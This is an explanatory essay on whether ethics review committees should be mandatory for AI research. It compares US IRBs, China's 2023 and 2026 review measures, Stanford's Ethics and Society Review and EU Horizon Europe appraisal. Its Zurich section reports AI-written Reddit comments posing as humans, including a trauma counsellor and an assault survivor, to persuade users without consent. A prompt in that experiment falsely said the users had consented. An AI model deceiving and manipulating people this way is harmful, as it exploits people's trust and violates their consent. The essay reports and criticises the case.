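# Should ethics review committees be mandatory for AI research and development?

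## What ethics committees do and how much AI research they cover

An ethics review committee examines research or development projects for ethical risk, usually before work begins, and can approve them, ask for changes or refuse them. Hospitals and universities set up the first ones to protect patients and volunteers. Countries differ on the newer question of whether artificial intelligence researchers and developers should have to go before one. China has required committees for ethically sensitive AI work since December 2023. Elsewhere, funders, publishers and employers mostly decide whether to require review.

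The effect of mandatory ethics review depends a good deal on who requires it. A law applies to everyone in the country, even when they change jobs. A funder can withhold a grant until a panel clears the project, as Stanford University has done, but this doesn't affect anyone who doesn't want the money. A conference or journal can reject papers that lack ethics review, though by then the work is usually finished. An employer, whether a company or a university, can require review of its researchers' work, but it can also drop the requirement.

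Researchers often face several of these at once. *EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) reports that Austrian law requires review of biomedical research but not of social science. Social scientists there still need a committee's approval, because journal editors ask for evidence of it and many funders require it.

### How an institutional review board decides

Ethics review grew out of medical abuse. After the trial of Nazi doctors at Nuremberg, the judges set out a code that put voluntary consent first. In the United States, reform followed press reports in 1972 that the Public Health Service had spent forty years observing untreated syphilis in several hundred Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. Congress passed the National Research Act two years later and created a commission to identify ethical principles for research on people. The commission's Belmont Report, published in 1979, set out respect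 for persons, beneficence and justice. Federal agencies adopted a shared regulation based on these principles, the Common Rule, in 1991 and revised it in 2017.

The American form of ethics committee is the institutional review board (IRB). It has at least five members, including one nonscientist and one person with no other tie to the institution. To approve a study, the board must find that the risks to participants are as small as sound design allows and reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. It also checks that researchers choose participants fairly, so that prisoners or the poor don't bear the burden just because they are easy to recruit. Participants must give informed consent unless the board waives it, which it can do for low-risk studies that would otherwise be impracticable. If the board rejects a study, no official of the institution can overrule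 it.

Ethics committees have real power, but only over some research. The Common Rule binds research that federal agencies conduct or fund. When the agencies revised it in 2017, they declined to extend it even to clinical trials without federal funding (*Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects*, Federal Register, 2017). Many universities choose to apply the same standards to all their research, but the Common Rule does not require companies to do so for AI work they fund themselves.

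Within that scope, a board can review only human-subjects research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule*, a project can qualify if the researcher obtains data by intervening or interacting with a person, or obtains "identifiable private information". For AI research, whether a project qualifies depends mostly on the word "private". The online guide Health Information & the Law defines identifiable private information, roughly, as data from which a person can be identified and which that person expects nobody will make public in that form. Information that is already public mostly does not qualify.

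### A model trained on public photographs

Suppose a developer downloads five million portraits from open web pages and trains a model to identify people by their faces. The developer never contacts anyone, so there is no intervention or interaction under the Common Rule. Anyone could view the photographs, so they probably don't count as private information, and a separate exemption covers secondary research on identifiable material that is publicly available. If a company funds the work, the Common Rule doesn't apply at all.

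A cautious university might send the project to its IRB anyway. The board can ask how the team stores the images, but under the Common Rule it is supposed to leave the "long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" out of its assessment. One such effect would be a police force later using the model to pick protesters out of a crowd, even though those protesters may not appear in the training data. This is societal harm, meaning harm to people outside a study caused by how others later use its results or systems. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) likewise describes IRBs as focusing much more on direct effects on subjects than on downstream applications.

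The exclusion stops boards from blocking research because their members dislike where the findings might lead. The regulation's example of a long-range effect is an effect on public policy, and a board that could weigh such effects might block a study of drug decriminalisation for that reason. Anyone who wants committees to judge the societal harm of AI has to explain why they wouldn't block AI research for the same reason.

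Researchers who work with large datasets have argued for a decade about which projects need ethics review. In 2014 Facebook drew heavy criticism for altering users' news feeds to see whether their moods changed. Cornell University's IRB had decided that the project did not need its review because Facebook had collected the data and the Cornell researchers worked only with results. Two years later Jacob Metcalf and Kate Crawford argued that the rules rest on the mistaken assumption that data already public can do no further harm, even though combining two harmless datasets can expose something that neither contained.

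Even people who work for AI researchers may not count as human subjects. A human subject is someone *about whom* a researcher obtains information, and an online worker who labels pictures of street signs supplies information about street signs. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) cites a survey by Santy and colleagues, which found that 0.8% of papers in natural language processing mention IRB review. This is mostly because many such papers involve no participants. Another survey it cites, by Shmueli and colleagues, is better evidence because it singles out papers that used crowdworkers, which were about 10% of those accepted at three major language-processing conferences. Only 17% of the papers that used crowdworkers mentioned payment, and fewer still mentioned an IRB. *Surveys Considered Harmful* (2024), a review of AI studies that survey people, found 20 papers that reported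 neither committee approval nor informed consent. Some of those teams may have had approval and not reported it, and practice differs between countries.

Some employers have partly filled the gap with their own ethics reviews. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) lists an ethics review programme at Microsoft Research, set up in 2013, and a review committee at Google DeepMind, set up in 2019.

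### Arguments for and against compulsion

The most practical argument for ethics review is that it comes early, when changing a study plan takes an afternoon. The same change may be impossible once a model is in use. Outsiders also notice things that a team absorbed in its own project misses, which is why *Human participants in AI research* calls for independent review before any data collection starts. A careful team could ask for review voluntarily, so the argument for making it mandatory concerns the teams that wouldn't. A laboratory that waits two months for a committee loses ground to a rival that doesn't, and requiring both to wait removes that disadvantage. Only a law, or a venue that every competitor needs, can do this, because one employer's policy binds only that employer and puts it slightly further behind.

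Grohmann adds that institutions don't build good ethics committees where review is voluntary. Austrian social scientists who want review often can't find a panel to provide it, so they lose access to international projects and desirable journals.

The objections come largely from social scientists, who went through an earlier expansion of medical-style review that many of them resented and that critics call "ethics creep". According to Grohmann, they complain that committees apply clinical-trial standards to research that doesn't resemble a trial, that members lack expertise in the field they are reviewing, and that researchers learn to fill in the form and stop thinking about the ethics. Committees already struggle with the number of applications, and members with biomedical training often feel unequipped to judge research that uses new technologies. Reviewing AI research would give committees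 more of the applications they find hardest to judge.

The expertise objection seems the most serious of these. It is partly about who sits on committees today, which institutions can change by recruiting machine-learning engineers. But it is much less clear that anyone, including an engineer, can predict from a project plan how other people will use a general-purpose model three years later.

### What review costs and whether it prevents harm

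The measurements of ethics review come from medicine, and they capture its cost much better than its benefit. In a 2005 study of American academic medical centres, Jeremy Sugarman and colleagues put the median cost of running an IRB at roughly $740,000 a year, with a range from about $170,000 to $4.7 million. These figures exclude most of what researchers lose through delays.

In 2006 Lee Green and colleagues reported a rough test of how consistently IRBs decide. They had submitted a single observational study to the IRBs of 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One board exempted the study, 10 gave it expedited review, 31 required full review and one rejected it as too risky. The process took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. Twelve boards asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. Multi-site medical research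 is an unusually bad case, and the 2017 revision of the Common Rule moved most such federally funded studies to a single board. But the disagreement is still hard to explain away, because the boards were applying the same regulation to the same study.

Lura Abbott and Christine Grady's 2011 systematic review of 43 empirical studies found plenty of research on how IRBs work and how much they vary, but no study that measured whether they protect participants. This gap is weak evidence against IRBs, since prevented abuses leave no trace and few institutions would let a random half of their studies go unreviewed. Still, advocates of extending IRBs to AI are proposing a model whose drawbacks are documented and whose main benefit is inferred from history.

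### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a research team posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The accounts posed as human. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that there were more than a thousand comments and that the invented personas included a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second language model guessed the target's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. The researchers' instructions to that model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) reports that the AI was three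 to six times more successful than humans at changing minds.

Swiss law probably did not require anyone to review this study. The country's Human Research Act covers research on disease and on the structure and function of the human body. The University of Zurich's *Wegleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), a guide for applicants, explains that studies of behaviour alone normally fall outside the Act. Secretly arguing with strangers about politics therefore does not normally bring a study under the Act, although taking a saliva sample does.

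In April 2024, a researcher at the University of Zurich asked the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences to review a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. Only one of the project's four studies involved AI bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, and the committee called that one "exceptionally challenging". A university spokesperson told 404 Media, for *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, that the committee had advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

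Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* reported that the researchers did not follow the committee's recommendations, which the university described as "not legally binding". The committee's rules of procedure, the University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), allow it to give a positive, conditional or negative opinion when a project leader requests one, but give it no power to stop a study. Yet when the team eventually wrote to the forum's moderators, it described the experiment as "approved" by the university's IRB and gave an approval number. The moderators published the exchange in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025).

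The team also changed its plan after the committee had seen it, switching from arguments based on values to arguments personalised to each target without consulting the committee again. The researchers had cited a provision for group applications, which lets a project register before the details of each study are settled. Under the committee's rules, a change requires a new application if it moves an answer on the faculty's ethics checklist from "no" to something less certain. A team whose study already involves deception and unwitting participants has already answered "yes" to the most alarming questions, so it can make the study considerably more intrusive without changing many answers. The 2025 guide keeps this test for group applications.

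The university says that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and began the experiment only afterwards, so no Zurich researcher or student was working on it at the time. This doesn't fit well with the formal warning that the principal investigator received. If the university is right, though, even a binding committee would have lost its authority over the lead researcher when the employment ended, whereas a legal duty would still have applied.

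The moderators complained and asked the university to prevent publication. The ethics committee's chair replied that the committee had no legal authority to do so, and the university added that the risks were minimal and the insights important. Outside experts disagreed. The information scientist Casey Fiesler, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), wrote, "Manipulating people in online communities using deception, without consent, is not 'low risk'". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University said that members of the forum may no longer trust that they are talking to people, a harm that a check on individual participants would miss. After the story broke in late April 2025 and Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers apologised and chose not to publish.

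A stronger committee might have stopped the experiment. The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons that she would have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing at which participants could withdraw their data. The moderators have since said that they would have refused, so requiring their permission would have ended the experiment in that form. Hurst also admitted that she might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist. The Zurich committee did identify the central problem, the conflict with the platform's rules, months before the first comment was posted, but it could only advise. The case is therefore a better argument against advisory review than against ethics review in general.

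The University of Zurich promised stricter scrutiny and coordination with online communities before future experiments. Its current checklist, *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), includes a question on whether a study fits the norms of the platform its participants use. According to the notes, researchers need not obey every local rule but must justify departures. A nearly identical checklist from 2022, headed Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät and apparently an earlier version, has no such question. But the 2022 checklist required researchers to apply to the committee if they answered "yes" to any of the main questions, and an application is now only "recommended".

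### What researchers have told surveys

A survey from before the release of ChatGPT gives some idea of how much oversight AI researchers would accept. In 2020 the journal *Nature* surveyed 480 researchers who worked on facial recognition, computer vision and AI. About 40% thought that scientists should get people's informed consent before using their faces in a facial-recognition dataset, and more than half thought this unnecessary. Many of these researchers therefore accepted roughly the Common Rule's position on scraped photographs.

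Zhang, Horowitz, Dafoe and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers who had published at the leading machine-learning conferences. They received 524 responses, about 17% of those they invited, and people who care about governance may have been more likely to reply. A strong majority agreed that machine-learning institutions should carry out prepublication review, a check for possible harm before work is released. This does not show support for compulsory committees, because the question was about what institutions should do with finished work. A researcher could agree with that and still oppose any law that let a panel refuse a project at the start.

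## China's compulsory AI ethics committees, 2023 to 2026

Chinese law gives ethics review committees the power that the Zurich committee lacked. In autumn 2023 ten government bodies issued the Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023). The Measures took effect on 1 December 2023 and apply to all of science and technology, including AI. Anyone who starts a project within their scope without approval, or goes beyond what the committee approved, breaks the rules.

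The scope is much wider than an American IRB's. Research on people or laboratory animals needs review, and so does work that only uses personal data. Work that involves no people or animals also needs review if it could create ethical risks for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. The developer who scraped five million portraits would therefore need approval in China, because the clause on personal data has no exception for photographs that are already public. The committee would also have to consider how the model will be applied, whereas an American board is concerned with the people being studied. But "public order" is vague enough that a committee could use it against a project that merely embarrasses the authorities.

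### How a committee decides

A committee needs at least seven members, including specialists in the relevant technology, people with a background in ethics or law, both men and women, and someone from outside the organisation. At least five must attend a meeting, and two-thirds of those present must agree, so as few as four votes can approve a project. Two members can review a project that poses no more than everyday risk. The committee normally decides within 30 days of accepting an application, but it can extend this in special circumstances. Applicants can appeal a decision only to the same committee.

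After approving a project, the committee must normally check on it at least once every 12 months, and it can suspend or end the work. Project leaders must report any change of plan that may alter the ethical risks. Under such a rule, the Zurich team would have had to tell its committee about its switch to personalised arguments.

Organisations must register a new committee on a national platform within 30 days and file a report on its work each year. The 2023 Measures list violations, such as forging an approval or obstructing a review, but leave the punishment to other laws. *企业或需自设伦理委员会* (顾, 尤 and colleagues, 2023), written by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, cites Article 112 of the Science and Technology Progress Law. Under that article, authorities can order an organisation to correct its conduct, recover public money and confiscate illegal gains. In serious cases they can also publicise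 the violation, impose administrative penalties and bar the offender from publicly funded research for a time. Losing access to public grants matters much more to a university than to a company that earns its money from subscriptions.

### The second review

Seven kinds of project need expert re-examination, a second review by a panel that government authorities convene. Four of them concern biology or brain implants. The other three cover AI:

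- human–machine integration systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithmic models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks.

The organisation's own committee decides whether a project is on the list. If it is, and the committee approves it, the organisation applies to a provincial department or a national ministry, which assembles at least five experts, none of whom can be from the original committee. The experts check that the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, taking into account "the actual situation of China's S&T development", and two-thirds of them must agree on the result. The committee then makes its final decision based on their opinion.

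The state can therefore block a project that a company's committee has approved, but it has no equivalent procedure for overturning a refusal, because only approved projects go to the panel.

### What the 2026 AI Measures added

Ten departments adopted separate rules for AI on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, and Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported their release on 3 April. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial English translation. The 2026 AI Measures keep the committees, the 30-day limit and the same three AI items for re-examination, and add detail on what reviewers should look for.

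Reviewers apply six criteria. Human well-being concerns whether the work has enough scientific and social value to justify its risks. Fairness covers the choice of training data and safeguards against discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation". A controllable and trustworthy system must cope with unusual conditions and let users intervene. Transparency means disclosing a system's purpose, logic and risks. Accountability depends on logs that let investigators trace a fault. The sixth criterion, privacy, had no heading of its own in the draft the government published for comment in August 2025.

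The criteria cover sensible things, but the Measures set no threshold for any of them. American boards disagreed widely about a single observational study even though they were applying a more settled regulation, so Chinese committees have even more room to disagree. Applicants must also assess the risks of the technology's "expected application". The draft would also have required them to assess the risks of misuse and abuse, which would cause much of the societal harm from a general-purpose model.

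An organisation without an adequate committee can use a service centre, a specialised body that reviews projects for others under government supervision. The 2023 Measures already allowed organisations to commission another committee, but small companies should find a permanent centre easier to use. Authorities can also hire a centre to re-examine projects. The final text bars a centre from both reviewing and re-examining the same project, a safeguard missing from the draft.

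Article 26 may matter more than either of these additions. Some AI products already need registration, filing or government approval under rules on deep synthesis (AI-generated or altered media), recommendation algorithms or generative AI services. If that procedure makes ethical compliance a condition, the organisation may be able to skip expert re-examination. The 2023 Measures contained a general waiver of this kind, but Article 26 names regimes that cover a large share of consumer AI. The industry ministry's explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (工业和信息化部科技司, 2026), presents the waiver as a way to lighten companies' compliance burden but doesn't specify which filing procedures examine ethics closely enough to qualify. If they all do, many of the public-facing systems on the list could avoid re-examination.

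### Does every AI company need a committee?

Article 9 of the 2026 AI Measures requires ethics committees "in accordance with" Article 4 of the 2023 Measures. Article 4 makes a committee compulsory for organisations that both work in fields such as AI and do research involving ethically sensitive areas. Others may set one up if they need it. Geopolitechs' claim that all universities, research institutions and companies engaged in AI development must establish ethics committees is therefore too broad, though it is a natural reading of the first half of Article 9.

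The draft, the Chinese Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025), required organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" to set up committees. *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (2025), an article in the Shanghai newspaper 新民晚报, quotes the same condition in Chinese. The requirement therefore depended on an organisation's means, whereas in the final text it depends on what the organisation works on. A rich company that makes only warehouse-scheduling software would probably have needed a committee under the draft and probably doesn't now. A ten-person start-up working on something sensitive might have pleaded lack of means under the draft, but can no longer do so.

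Neither set of Measures defines "sensitive". Lawyers at Han Kun criticized the omission in 2023, but the 2026 text did not correct it. Until regulators define the term, companies largely have to decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

A company that doesn't need a committee must still send a project to a service centre for review if it poses ethical risks of the kinds that the 2026 AI Measures cover. Local rules can cover more projects. The Chongqing Science and Technology Bureau's guidelines, *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024), list activities in AI management, development, supply and use among those that need review.

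### An emotional-companion system, with dates

Suppose a company wants to develop a chatbot that remembers its users' troubles and comforts them, and its committee decides that the project is a human–machine integration system with a strong effect on emotions. This is a judgement call, because the Measures don't define "human–machine integration system" and a stricter reader might limit it to devices attached to the body. But officials do worry about such products. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) names emotional dependence as one of the risks behind the government's work on ethics review.

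The committee accepts the application on 1 September 2026, has until 1 October to decide, and approves the project that day. The provincial authority receives the request for re-examination on 8 October, after the National Day holiday, and must reply by 7 November. The experts agree with the committee, which issues its final approval on 10 November, ten weeks after it accepted the application. The company then has until 10 December to register the project on the national platform. The first follow-up review is due by about 10 May 2027, because projects on the list normally need one at least every six months.

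The process could take longer, because the committee can extend its own 30-day period if the case is complex or the documents are incomplete. It must name the new deadline, but the Measures set no maximum extension. If the risks later change significantly, perhaps because the company redesigns the chatbot for teenagers, the project has to go through both reviews again.

The review process could also be much shorter. If the company must file the chatbot as a generative AI service, and that filing covers ethics, Article 26 may remove the second review, leaving the company's own committee as the only ethics panel to judge the project.

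On 23 June 2026 the Chinese social app Soul, which offers AI companions, set up an AI ethics and governance committee, according to 澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026). The committee has outside members from law, ethics, sociology and youth research, and its duties include assessing new products in advance. Its chair is Tao Ming, Soul's chief technology officer. The 2023 Measures require independence and make members with a conflict of interest step aside, but they don't bar an executive from the chair. A chief technology officer probably can't be disinterested about the company's main technology.

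### How many organisations had complied by 2024

The best evidence on compliance is a survey analysed in *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* (夏, 王 and 葛, 2026). Between May and July 2024, 313 institutions in fields such as medicine, life sciences and AI gave usable answers. The person in charge of ethics review or ethics management answered for each institution.

| Type of institution | Number surveyed | Share with an ethics committee |
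|---|---|---|
| Health institutions | 53 | 100% |
| Universities | 99 | 86.9% |
| Research institutes | 72 | 77.8% |
| Companies | 89 | 19.1% |

Of the 89 companies, 17 had a committee, and only four of those committees had at least the required seven members. Yet 84 companies said they assess the ethical risks of their projects in some way. Either companies do a lot of informal review or they overstated how much they do.

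The sample is a poor guide to AI developers, because the researchers sent the questionnaire to institutions that had held national grants for biomedicine and population health. Drug companies often rely on the ethics committees of the hospitals that run their trials, which may explain part of the low figure. Some of the companies may also have had no legal duty to form a committee. The survey took place only months after the 2023 Measures came into force and almost two years before the AI rules, so compliance may well have improved since. The undersized committees are harder to excuse, because those companies had set up a committee and still missed one of the simplest requirements.

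### The 2026 pilot and the missing penalties

The industry ministry ran a pilot of AI ethics review from 1 June to 30 November 2026. *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the plan. Provinces would nominate one or two cities each, build committees and service centres, and carry out at least three expert re-examinations. The ministry would monitor progress monthly and use the experience to write technical standards and update the list of high-risk projects.

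Three re-examinations is a modest target for six months, which suggests the second review was still rare when the pilot began. According to 姜 (2026), in *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*, the ministry said on 26 August that it was organising reviews in several cities, but the article gives no figures. In late November, Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026) covered the founding of a new academic body without mentioning the pilot. No results appear to be public as of early December, but the pilot had ended only days earlier.

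Official statements and commentary on the regime don't name any AI project that a committee refused or any organisation the authorities punished. Committees don't have to publish their decisions, and a company has no reason to advertise that its own panel rejected a product, so the lack of known refusals proves little. The lack of known penalties is slightly stronger evidence that none were imposed, because Article 112 provides for publicity in serious cases, but smaller penalties could easily have gone unreported.

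### How foreign analysts read the regime

Sheehan (2022), in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, compared three Chinese approaches to AI governance for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Sheehan called the science ministry's approach the lightest because it relied on companies and researchers to supervise themselves. That was before either set of Measures, and the ministry has since made what it then encouraged a legal duty and added a state-run second review. But companies still largely supervise themselves, since each appoints and pays its own committee and is the first to investigate its own violations. Sheehan also judged that the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, was more powerful than the science ministry. Article 26 fits that judgement, since filing under the rules for online algorithms can now replace review by the ethics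 experts.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts more weight on politics. Its summary of the Chinese Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's draft describes the purpose of review as confirming that AI doesn't endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". The rules do reflect this political concern, since they cover public order and list systems that can sway public opinion for re-examination. CSET's summary fairly describes what the state fears most, but it is a poor guide to what applicants must address. None of the six final criteria mentions the Party, and most of them, such as bias, privacy and explainability, would look familiar in a European policy document.

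Geopolitechs calls the system a "quasi-administrative approval process" and compares it to the regulation of medicines. This is about right for projects on the list, unless Article 26 exempts them. The comparison fails for all other projects, because a drug company can't license a medicine by convening its own panel. The 2024 survey makes the comparison look even weaker, at least for that early period. Geopolitechs also writes that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but the 2026 AI Measures themselves contain no such requirement.

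### What Chinese authors criticise

Some of the bluntest criticism comes from Chinese specialists in medical ethics. 周, 孙 and 周 (2024), in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, wrote that committees facing grant deadlines often approve applications without examining them, and that some projects get no real review even after they win funding. They said that most companies and institutes working on AI and similar technologies had no committee, and that some organisations deliberately avoided setting one up even though they knew they needed it. They doubted that smaller companies could run a good committee alone.

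Another complaint is that committees lack expertise. 夏 and colleagues found too few members with training in ethics, law or sociology, and noted that the public has no formal way to take part. In 张 (2026), in *AI与伦理*, the medical ethicist Liu Junrong says that review committees still vary in ability and that a committee without the right specialist should at least hire an independent adviser. Liu was talking about medicine, where Chinese committees have the most experience.

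周 and colleagues expected expert re-examination to have problems too. Panels in different places have little experience and no common standard, so they could let a dangerous project through or stop a harmless one. Re-examination also requires the authorities to know that a high-risk project exists. They thought it unrealistic to depend on researchers and institutions to report such projects, because researchers may avoid review, knowingly or not, and institutions may report late or not at all.

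## Review as a condition of research funding: Stanford and the European Union

A funder can make ethics review a condition of a grant even where no law like China's requires it. Stanford University does this for a few dozen AI proposals a year, and the European Union does it for every project in its main research programme.

### How Stanford's review works

Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to examine the harms to society that an IRB doesn't review. It covers grants that the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) awards to Stanford researchers. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the process in *ESR*, and several of them helped design and run it.

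Applicants attach a short statement to their proposal. In the first part, they describe the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. In the second, they set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and say how their own design applies them. For example, if a medical algorithm might work worse for Black patients, the principle could be to audit all such algorithms for bias, and the project would collect the data for an audit. The organisers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

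HAI first judges scientific merit, then sends only the proposals it wants to fund to a faculty panel. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from the applicants' broad field and one from a different background. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. The applicants see the comments but not the score. The chairs use the scores to choose proposals to discuss at a meeting. The panel then clears some proposals and asks the other applicants to respond. This exchange continues until the panel is satisfied or, as a last resort, recommends against funding.

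HAI makes the final decision, so the panel can only advise, like the ethics committee in Zurich. But HAI doesn't release the money until the process is complete, whereas the Zurich team could go ahead anyway.

### A stress sensor for the workplace

In one proposal, researchers in medicine and electrical engineering wanted to measure stress at work without invasive equipment. They recognised in their statement that repressive governments and oppressive employers could use the technology for surveillance. They promised to take privacy seriously but named no principles or design features that would protect anyone.

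The panel asked for specific features, and one member pointed the team to earlier work on giving participants their own stress readings. The researchers met one of the chairs and then wrote a response about how they would protect their data, but it still didn't cover what would happen once a company sold the technology. After another exchange, they promised that every paper from the project would explain the privacy-preserving parts of their design and why these mattered. The panel accepted this and recommended the grant.

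The panel identified the right problem, but the remedy it got was rather weak, because an employer who buys a stress sensor has no obligation to read the papers behind it or follow their advice. The panel could perhaps have asked for licence terms that kept individual readings from employers.

### What the first evaluation found

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked for a response from all six large projects and from ten of the seed projects (29%). It eventually supported all 41, although at least one member had wanted to veto several.

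Bernstein and colleagues counted the issues that applicants and panel members raised about the 35 seed proposals. These were the most common:

| Issue | Proposals where applicants raised it | Proposals where the panel raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data or participants | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an IRB, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Involving affected people in design and use | 13 | 8 |
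| Misuse by others | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

For 26 of the 35 proposals, the panel raised an issue that the applicants had missed. This is probably the best evidence for the review, because it comes from documents written at the time rather than from researchers' later memories. However, the panel suggested ways to reduce a risk for only six proposals, and some researchers complained that it listed worries without indicating how serious they were.

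Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey afterwards. Of these, 58%, or about thirteen people, said the review had influenced their project's design. All were willing to go through it again, but 37% of those whom the panel hadn't asked for a response would do so only if they had to.

The interviews suggest a more modest effect. Of 16 researchers from 15 projects, four could name a concrete change they had made, and two of those described significant changes. One engineering team was thinking of making privacy its main research question. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later. Another said the panel's advice might have changed the project, but the team had already collected the data in question.

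None of this can show that the review reduced harm. Researchers were reporting on themselves, and those from 12 projects didn't answer. Some had applied to HAI partly because of the review, so they may have cared more about ethics than most. The evaluation also had no comparison group of similar projects that skipped the review, so it can't show whether a team that added privacy protections after the panel's comments would have added them anyway. Even a good comparison of project designs wouldn't show whether fewer people got hurt, because most harms the panel considers would appear years later, through products that other people build. In the survey, 73% of respondents thought the review had made public criticism of their project less likely, but a project can avoid criticism and still do harm.

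### Stanford's review since 2021

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), a submission to the US National Science Foundation by scholars who work on the ESR. Bias came up in 80% of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. These figures show what reviewers worry about, not whether the review works. No study of outcomes seems to have followed the 2021 one.

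The submission does describe a case where the review went beyond paperwork. A team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised from an example in the ESR's instructions that someone could use it to design poisons. The team offered to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor how people used it, and the panel encouraged them to do more. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that existing guidance was inadequate. They voluntarily went back to the ESR, which began developing a framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine.

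The requirement is still in force. Applicants for Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, whose proposals are due in August 2026, must submit a one-page ESR statement, and the panel's recommendation is one of the selection criteria. The Stanford Daily reports that researchers have also asked the panel to look at projects outside the grant process, and that the organisers have begun expanding the review into other areas of engineering and technology. CASBS, the Stanford social science centre that helps run the review, presents it as a model for other organisations and has foundation money to expand it. However, other universities do not appear to require a similar review for their own grants.

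### How the EU reviews the projects it funds

The regulation that set up Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, makes an ethics appraisal a condition of funding. Applicants must identify all foreseeable ethics issues in a project's objective, implementation and "likely impact". Likely impact includes the societal harm that American IRBs exclude. Many projects also need approval from local ethics committees.

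Applicants begin with a table of ethics issues, which has had a separate category for AI since Horizon Europe began. They must currently say whether their project involves the "development, deployment and/or use of Artificial Intelligence" (Slovak Academy of Sciences, *Ethics Issues table*, 2026). Those who answer yes must say whether this could raise concerns about human rights and values, and how they will deal with them. *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026) adds a more specific question about whether the system could stigmatise or discriminate against people. A good answer describes concrete steps, such as testing an algorithm for bias during development. According to Karatzas (2022), the scientific evaluators judge whether a proposed AI system is technically robust, and the ethics experts take their view into account.

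According to European Commission (2022) slides, ethics experts then screen each proposal in line for funding, normally with two experts per proposal. They can clear a project, clear it on condition that it appoints an independent ethics adviser or board, or send it for a fuller assessment if the issues are serious or complex. At least four outside experts carry out that assessment before anyone signs the grant agreement. They can add specific requirements to the agreement, and after a second assessment they can declare the project unacceptable, which bars EU funding. The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) lists AI that involves human–machine cooperation among its examples of serious or complex issues. Fernandez-Ranada's examples include web-crawling and the use of deception that may harm participants. The developer with five million scraped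 portraits and the Zurich team on Reddit could therefore both have expected the fuller assessment if they had applied for EU money.

The Commission can check or audit a project while it is running, and researchers must report any substantial new ethics issue.

### Why so few EU projects now get conditions

The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) covers 14,969 funded projects that had been through the ethics appraisal. Experts cleared 90.6% without conditions and attached conditions to the other 1,406 (9.4%). Under the previous programme, Horizon 2020, 55% received conditions. The Commission gives no separate figure for AI.

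FFG (2023), a presentation from Austria's research promotion agency, explains that under Horizon 2020 an ethics issue led to requirements in the grant agreement. Experts now flag issues but leave researchers to handle most of them under existing law, unless an issue is serious or complex. By FFG's figures, 57% of eligible proposals still raised at least one issue.

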